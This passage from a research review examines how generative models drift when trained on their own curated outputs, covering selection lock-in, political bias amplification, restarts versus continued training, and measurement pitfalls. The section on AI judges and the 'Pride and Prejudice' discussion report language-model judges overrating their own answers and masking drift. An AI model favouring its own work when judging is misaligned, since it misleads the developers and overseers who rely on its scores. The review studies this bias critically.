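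Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. Without real data, any single output can be a stable point, because users come to like an output when it is the only one the model produces. Their proof guarantees lock-in only late in the process, when users' preferences closely match one output and it already makes up more than 75% of the total. The required share is higher if other outputs have similar features. The example shows how a small early lead can win, but the proof doesn't establish that every such lead will. The guarantee also fails if two outputs have the same features, since users then have no reason to prefer one over the other.

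Enough real data can remove this dependence on the start. If a fifth of the training data in the example is real and evenly divided between warm and cool, the model still settles at 81% of whichever colour led at the start. If more than a third is real, the model always returns to 50% of each colour and users lose their preference.

Wei and colleagues prove that there is a single outcome for any K if the curated share s is small enough:

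$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}\left(2+e^{2\tau}\right), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

L_p limits how much a change in the model can affect the selected data, and L_w does the same for a change in users' preferences. At a sharpness of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w is about 109. If preferences are fixed, only L_p matters, and the proof requires more than 99.3% real data. If preferences can change, the proof requires more than 99.7%. The example needed only about 33% real data.

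The gap is even larger for the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a sharpness of 5. At that sharpness, the proof for changing preferences guarantees stability only if fewer than one image in ten billion is curated, but the loop stayed stable when 10% of images were curated.

The experiments are weaker evidence about changing tastes than they appear. With the main value of β, 0.01, users would still have 82% of their original preference after 20 rounds. In the runs without real data, airplanes or cats took over mainly because users strongly preferred them from the start, so the same would probably have happened with fixed preferences. Wei and colleagues found that other values of β mainly changed how fast preferences shifted and did not remove the lock-in.

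In the runs with 90% real data, the two groups of users still had very different preferences after 20 rounds. The outputs were similar because so little of the data was curated. Even with fixed preferences, the formula for very large K predicts only 19% for the favourite class. None of these runs started with indifferent users, so they didn't test whether a small lead in the outputs alone could create a preference.

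Under the rule for users' tastes, which is also simple, people always grow to like what they see more often. Real users may get tired of a style, and demand for something different could then stop the early leader. Wei and colleagues discuss more complex responses and separate groups of users as possible extensions.

### AI judges as selectors

An AI judge can have its own preferences, including one for text that resembles what it writes. In *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked six language models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to score answers from 1 to 5. The answers came from people and from the same six models, and fifty human annotators also scored them.

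The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate human ones. The preference for their own good answers was clearest in ChatGPT and GPT-4. These two also scored similarly, often giving either 1 or 5 and tending to give low scores to Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Two judges from the same company may therefore be a less independent check than two from different companies.

A judge that scores its own answers highly isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Researchers can check by comparing the judge's scores with human scores for the same answers. If the judge and people both rate the judge's answers half a point above a competitor's, there is no sign of favouritism. If people see no difference, the half point is probably bias, although people can also misjudge an answer, especially on a technical subject.

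Yang and colleagues asked models for deliberately bad answers as well as good ones. People easily recognized ChatGPT's worst answers, but other models could still give them fairly high scores. This suggests that AI judges share weaknesses, in addition to preferring their own work. The models in the study date from 2023, so the results may not apply to current judges.

Even a slight bias could have a large effect if the same judge selected in every round. Suppose a judge chooses its own style in 55% of comparisons between equally good answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If 10% of answers have that style at the start, half will have it after about 22 rounds with K = 2, or 11 with very large K, assuming perfect training and no real data. A developer who checked a few hundred of the judge's decisions might not notice a bias this small.

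A preference for AI-written text would also reduce the share of real data. Suppose a developer collects web pages of which 65% are human-written, and a judge repeatedly selects one page from a large set. If AI-written pages have a reward advantage of 1, only 41% of the selected pages will be human-written. The judge would then strengthen the drift both by selecting for its own preferences and by removing some of the human-written pages that limit them.

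When many developers use the same judge, their models acquire the same preference even if they never train on each other's outputs. Suppose 60% of one model's answers and 20% of another's are formal, and both developers select with a judge that gives formal answers an advantage of 1. With very large K, the shares are 97% and 83% after three rounds. After five, they are more than 99% and 97%, so the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 2, and both models give formal answers far more often than either did at the start.

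Different people have different biases, which can partly cancel out, whereas a single judge applies the same bias to every choice. If a developer divides the choices equally among four judges and only one favours formal answers, that preference is about a quarter as strong when K = 2. The benefit depends on the judges being independent, and judges from different companies may not be if they were all trained on the same model's answers.

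Developers may also replace a judge with a newer model, whose preferences reflect its own training data. In the earlier example, users' tastes moved a tenth of the way toward the model's outputs each round. If a new judge's preferences fully matched the latest outputs, a model starting with 60% warm pictures would reach 93% after six rounds instead of fourteen. Keeping the old judge would prevent this feedback, but any bias it had would affect every round.

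## Why the experiments disagree

The image experiments in which airplanes came to dominate had a selector in every round. The supervised runs of Roe and colleagues had none, and most traits stayed level or faded. But these experiments also differed in the kind of model, the training method and the amount of data. Three studies of political bias help separate these causes. In their main experiments, bias changed without anyone selecting outputs, though not always in the same direction.

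### A growing lean in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked the political lean of GPT-2 over ten rounds. They first fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. That model wrote a synthetic version of every article, and they fine-tuned the next model on those versions, repeating the process each round. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled each text as left, centre or right.

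GPT-2 wrote few left-leaning articles even before the team fine-tuned it. At that point, 47.9% of its articles were centrist and 46.8% leaned right. After training on the balanced real articles, 53.7% leaned right. That share rose to 67.6% in the sixth synthetic round and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35% during the synthetic rounds, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

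The largest error arose before the loop began. Only a third of the real articles leaned right, but the share in the first model's output was 20 points higher. The synthetic rounds added at most another 14 points. One likely cause is that the models always chose the most probable next word, which can exaggerate a slight lean, as Taori and Hashimoto had found with repetition in GPT-2's output.

The rise disappeared when the team kept 10% of the real articles in every round, or kept all the earlier data. In the tenth round, 41.9% and 42.7% of the articles leaned right, respectively. Both figures are well below the 53.7% for the model trained only on real articles, so the influence of the real data can't be the full explanation. The team ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

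In a second setup, the first model was trained only on centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds, and keeping 10% of the real articles did not prevent this. The real articles were all centrist, so they pushed the share towards 100%. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that real data can stop model collapse without stopping bias, but the result shows that real data can protect a model from a leaning only when the data doesn't have that leaning itself.

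The models' neurons provide better evidence that bias and collapse are separate. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the political lean, 1,033 had weights that changed along with the quality of the text, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons, so a neuron in one group was only slightly more likely than average to be in the other.

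### One pull with three outcomes

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) restarted training in each of 20 rounds and added new human text each time. For each round they drew one of four small base models at random (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B or Falcon3-1B). On average, three quarters of a model's synthetic data therefore came from models with a different base. The experiment is one of the few loops in which separately developed models learned from each other.

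The political test used 2021 tweets by US senators, in five mixtures from all left-leaning to all right-leaning. A larger Llama model scored the output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). The bias shrank when the human tweets were strongly partisan on either side and grew when they leaned moderately left. When they leaned moderately right, the output ended up leaning left.

A single pull toward the models' own leaning can produce all three outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that this leaning is 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral, and that after 20 rounds the output lies halfway between 40 and the human tweets. Human tweets at 10 then lead to output at 25, and tweets at 90 lead to output at 65, so both extremes become milder. Tweets at 46 lead to output at 43, which is further from neutral. Tweets at 54 lead to output at 47, which is on the other side of neutral.

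Iterated learning predicts this drift toward the original model's leanings, which new human text partly held back. The GPT-2 result fits the same account if GPT-2 itself leaned right. When Kovač and colleagues used only one of the four base models for a whole chain, the results hardly changed, although the Falcon3 chain leaned slightly further left and the Llama chain slightly less far left. The four developers' models evidently had similar leanings, so training on each other's outputs could not have cancelled the drift.

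The human data also affected how much quality and variety the output lost. On general tweets, the loss was negligible when a sixteenth of each round's new data was synthetic. It grew as the synthetic share rose to about half, then changed little. On Wikipedia paragraphs, variety fell most at intermediate synthetic shares. The team then ran 1,600 chains on 800 smaller collections of text. Chains tended to deteriorate more on collections with a varied vocabulary and less on high-quality ones, and a wide range of meanings helped to preserve quality. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same loop because one used tweets and the other used encyclopedia articles.

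In a further experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained each model on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together and had it write for all three domains. They found 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss in the output. In 18 of them, the property and the loss belonged to the same domain. Of the 72 possible links between different domains, chance alone would make three or four look significant, so the three they found are no evidence of influence across domains.

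A preference may still spread beyond where it started. The experiment measured quality and variety, not political lean or any planted trait, and a separate instruction told the model which domain to write for. In OpenAI's models, mentions of goblins spread well beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged them.

### User feedback and restarts

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly compared restarted and continued training. In a "performative" loop, a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives, in this case because users whom the model serves badly gradually stop using it. For a news-writing task, the team simulated this by reducing the share of prompts taken from left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The feedback changed what the model wrote about, but nobody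 selected among its outputs.

In the study's control, the mix of prompts changed in the same way, but people had written all the continuations. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B wrote right-leaning text on a balanced test.

| Training | Start | After three rounds, model-written data | After three rounds, human-written data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% | 11.6 points |
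| Restarted | 55.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 4.0 points |

Under restarted training, the lean rose by 5 points even with human-written data, so the changing prompts probably caused more than half of the 9-point rise. The remaining 4 points could be partly chance, since each figure comes from a test of 1,000 articles and has a margin of error of about 3 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 11.6 points under continued training.

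Wang, Cai and colleagues also report that user feedback makes bias grow faster, particularly under continued training. But their ordinary loop reused the same prompts in every round, while the feedback loop used new ones. In tests with Llama-2-7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 70.6% in the ordinary loop and to 74.0% with feedback. With new prompts but no change in the mix, the share reached 74.6%, so the new prompts may explain the whole difference.

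In another test, half of the synthetic data came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model being trained, and half from Llama-3.1-8B. The right-leaning share rose from 61.6% to 71.8% with continued training and to 69.6% with restarts. Most of the rise came in the first round, as in Proskurina and colleagues' study, so the result is weak evidence of compounding.

The team also tried to reduce the bias through selection. For each prompt, the model wrote at least four versions, and a program preferred those that were fluent and close in meaning to the real continuation. The program also kept more text from the shrinking group. On the news task, this limited the bias better than keeping all the earlier data, which only slowed its growth. Selection can therefore counteract a drift as well as cause one, though here the program relied on human text for comparison.

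### Restarts under different training methods

In both this study and Roe and colleagues' experiments, traits grew more when the weights carried over between rounds than when training restarted. But Roe and colleagues saw this mainly with DPO, whereas Wang, Cai and colleagues saw it with supervised finetuning. In Wang, Cai and colleagues' preliminary DPO runs, the right-leaning share did not grow under either method. It went from 63.1% to 61.3% with continued training and to 62.5% with restarts.

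The DPO results probably differ because of how the preference pairs were chosen. Roe and colleagues' pairs favoured the planted trait in every round, whereas Wang, Cai and colleagues ranked answers only by how well-formed the text was. There was no particular reason for their chosen answers to lean further right than the rejected ones, so the pairs gave continued training no political preference to reinforce.

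The supervised results are harder to reconcile. Wang, Cai and colleagues may have moved their model's weights much further, because they trained on 5,000 examples five times over in each round, while Roe and colleagues mostly used between a few dozen and a thousand. The political lean also differed from many of the planted traits in that it was already present in the original model, and it matched the majority of the training data. If models exaggerate the majority view in every round, as Liu and colleagues' models did in a single round, the exaggerations would add up under continued training.

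Restarts therefore seem a sensible precaution, but they don't remove a bias that the training data carries forward. In Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, restarts would make no difference, because a perfectly trained model depends only on its data.

### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main loops. "Not compared" means that the researchers did not test restarted against continued training.

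| Experiment | Selection in every round | Start of each round | Real data | Model | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues, airplanes | One preference | Not compared | None | Image generator | 10 | Airplanes dominated |
| Wei and colleagues, airplanes | One preference | Not compared | None | Image generator | 20 | Rose from 10% to over 95% |
| Wei and colleagues, airplanes | One preference | Not compared | 90% | Image generator | 20 | Classes stayed nearly even |
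| Wei and colleagues, sports news | One preference | Not compared | None | GPT-2 | 10 | Rose to over 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues, colours | Opposed preferences | Not compared | 40–50% | Two image generators | 54 | Depended on cross-model shares |
| Vu and colleagues | None | Not compared | 50% | Three models, 0.35 billion parameters | 15 | Models became alike |
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | None | Mostly restarted | None | Up to 70 billion | Up to 20 | Mostly level or fading |
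| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newest answers preferred | Continued | None | 4 billion | At least 4 | Often grew strongly |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newest answers preferred | Restarted | None | 4 billion | At least 4 | Mostly level |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | None | Restarted | None | GPT-2 | 10 | Right-leaning share grew |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | None | Restarted | 10% | GPT-2 | 10 | Right-leaning share fell |
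| Kovač and colleagues, senators | None | Restarted | New text every round | 1–1.7 billion | 20 | Moved toward the models' own leaning |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, supervised | None | Continued | None | 8 billion | 3 | Grew |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, supervised | None | Restarted | None | 8 billion | 3 | Grew less |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, DPO | Well-formed text preferred | Both | None | 1.5–8 billion | 3 | No growth |

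(The entry for Wang, Wu and colleagues' restarts follows the later study, which describes their loop as retraining from the base model.)

Much of the disagreement comes from the first column of conditions. In most of the image experiments the selector favoured the measured trait, and in most of the language experiments it did not. The one text loop in the table that used K-way choice behaved like the image loops, but it used GPT-2, an older model. None of the loops combined a recent language model with a selector that favoured the measured trait in every round.

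The evidence on real data has a similar gap. Mixing in 10% real data was enough to stop the drift in GPT-2 when no one selected the outputs, but the clearest success against a strong selector used 90%. Disagreement among selectors has been tested even less in language models, and the main evidence comes from image generators, simulations and small tests with GPT-2.

### How measurements mislead

Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Measuring bias as a share of outputs relies on a classifier that must give every text a political label. By the tenth round, the GPT-2 articles were largely incoherent, yet the classifier still labelled them left, centre or right. Even the first model's version of one article about immigration repeated a sentence about Donald Trump's position several times, and the classifier labelled it centrist with more than 99% confidence. Kovač and colleagues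 let their judge mark a text as not political, which avoids part of this problem.

Scores can also exaggerate a change or mislead readers about what it means. In a second task, Wang, Cai and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred factual qualities to creative ones. The raw scores always lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the team stretched this range before comparing the loops, so small differences look large. In a third task, a model's overall accuracy on mathematics problems fell, but the gap between its accuracy on easy and hard problems narrowed, which would normally count as less bias.

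A high average reward has a similar weakness, since Zhang and colleagues' models reached one by producing blurry fields of colour. It is safer to report the reward alongside the variety of the outputs and a measure of quality that the selector did not use.

Quality and variety need separate measures, since measuring only accuracy can miss a loss of variety. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained language models on logical expressions because a program can check whether these are correct. Over successive rounds, the outputs remained correct but became less varied, at a rate that depended on the proportion of generated data. Adding new data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

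Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, can be misleading in these loops. Lower perplexity usually indicates better text, but in the GPT-2 experiment it fell while the articles got worse, because repeated sentences are easy to predict. Roe and colleagues added a version of the measure that covers only short blocks of text, so that a model can't use earlier repetitions to predict later ones.

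Another problem is that AI judges prefer their own text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this bias in all six language models they tested in *Pride and Prejudice*. When the models revised their work using their own feedback, the text became more fluent but the bias grew. Larger model size and accurate outside feedback reduced it. If a judge in a training loop shares the bias it is supposed to detect, the drift may look smaller than it is, or even look like an improvement.

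This may have happened in the senators experiment. If the Llama judge treated mildly left-leaning tweets as neutral, some of the apparent shift to the centre was actually a shift to the left. Kovač and colleagues compared the judge's quality scores with human ratings and found a correlation of about 0.52, similar to that of an established AI judge. They don't report a similar check for political lean. The labels used for the GPT-2 classifier are more independent because they came from experts and the public. However, they apply to whole news outlets, and a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral article.

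Sampling settings can imitate a selector. Temperature, T, controls how strongly a model favours its more probable words. If a trait depends on a single choice of word and each model copies its data perfectly, one round changes the probability of each option to

$$p_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; p_t(x)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model produces an optimistic word 60% of the time and a pessimistic one 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, the optimistic share rises to 98% after ten rounds, even though nobody prefers the optimistic word. At a temperature of 1.5, it falls to almost exactly 50%. The share stays at 60% only at a temperature of 1.

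The three studies of political bias used very different sampling settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues always took the most probable word, equivalent to a temperature of zero. Kovač and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 but excluded words less than a fifth as likely as the top choice, which can eliminate rare options. Wang, Cai and colleagues generated their training data at a temperature of 1 but measured bias on the most probable text. If a model had a 55% chance of continuing each article with right-leaning text, the most probable continuation could lean right for every article.

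A control loop can remove many of these errors. It should be identical to the main loop, including the number of outputs, the prompts and the sampling settings, except that it chooses which outputs to keep at random. The effect of selection is then the difference between the two loops. Both loops need several runs with different random seeds, because testing one model on more questions measures that model more precisely but does not show how much the result would change with a new seed.

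### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment could use three current open models of similar size from different developers, such as a Qwen, an Olmo and a Gemma model. The measured trait, such as whether an answer contains an analogy, should be harmless, easy to count and moderately common, so that it can rise or fall. The researchers would first adjust all three models until about 20% of their answers contained an analogy. For the real data, they would use human-written answers with the same share of analogies.

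In each round, every model would write two answers to each of several thousand new prompts. The experiment would vary four conditions independently:

- The selector keeps one answer at random, or all three models' selectors prefer analogies, or two prefer them and one prefers answers without them.
- Training restarts from the adjusted original model or continues from the previous round.
- The real-data share is zero, 10% or 50%.
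- The cross-model share is zero or two thirds, with all three models contributing equally in the second case.

This gives 36 combinations. Repeating each one five times, with ten rounds and three models, would take 5,400 short training runs, all using supervised finetuning and a temperature of 1. A simple program could count the analogies, human raters could check a sample, and a judge from a fourth developer could score coherence.

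For a reward gap of 1, the K-way choice formula gives exact predictions for several of the settings.

| View | Comparison that tests it | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection amplifies | A shared preference against random choice, without real data or exchange | 98% against 20% after ten rounds, with or without restarts |
| Traits persist or fade | The same comparison, with restarts | Both stay near 20% or fall, or the text breaks down before the trait dominates |
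| Real data bounds the drift | A shared preference with no real data, 10% or 50% | 98%, 78% and 30% after ten rounds |
| Exchange makes models alike | Random choice with and without exchange | Differences between the models shrink, but their average stays level |
| Exchange can reverse a preference | Two selectors for analogies and one against, with half real data | The third model settles at 14% alone but at 23% with exchange |

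The most informative comparison has a shared preference, restarts and no real data, because the first two views lead to opposite predictions for it. If analogies rise there nearly as fast as under continued training, the data alone can carry a preference forward, and restarts offer little protection. If they rise only under continued training, the weights are essential, and Ferbach and colleagues' formula leaves out something important about real training. The result could also fall in between, since Wei and colleagues' image generators drifted in the predicted direction but more slowly.

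If analogies drift in the random-choice loops, which have no selector, and each model moves in its own direction, the models' original leanings are the likely cause. The researchers should also start some runs with the models at 10%, 20% and 30% to check that exchange reduces differences, since there would otherwise be little difference to remove.

The full experiment would be expensive, but a useful first version needs only four settings, which combine random or shared selection with restarted or continued training. None of them would include real data or exchange, and together they would take 600 training runs. Researchers could then repeat the four settings with DPO, using the kept answer as the chosen one and the discarded answer as the rejected one. If continued DPO amplified the trait under a shared preference but not under random choice, the cause would be a consistent preference rather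 than continued training itself.
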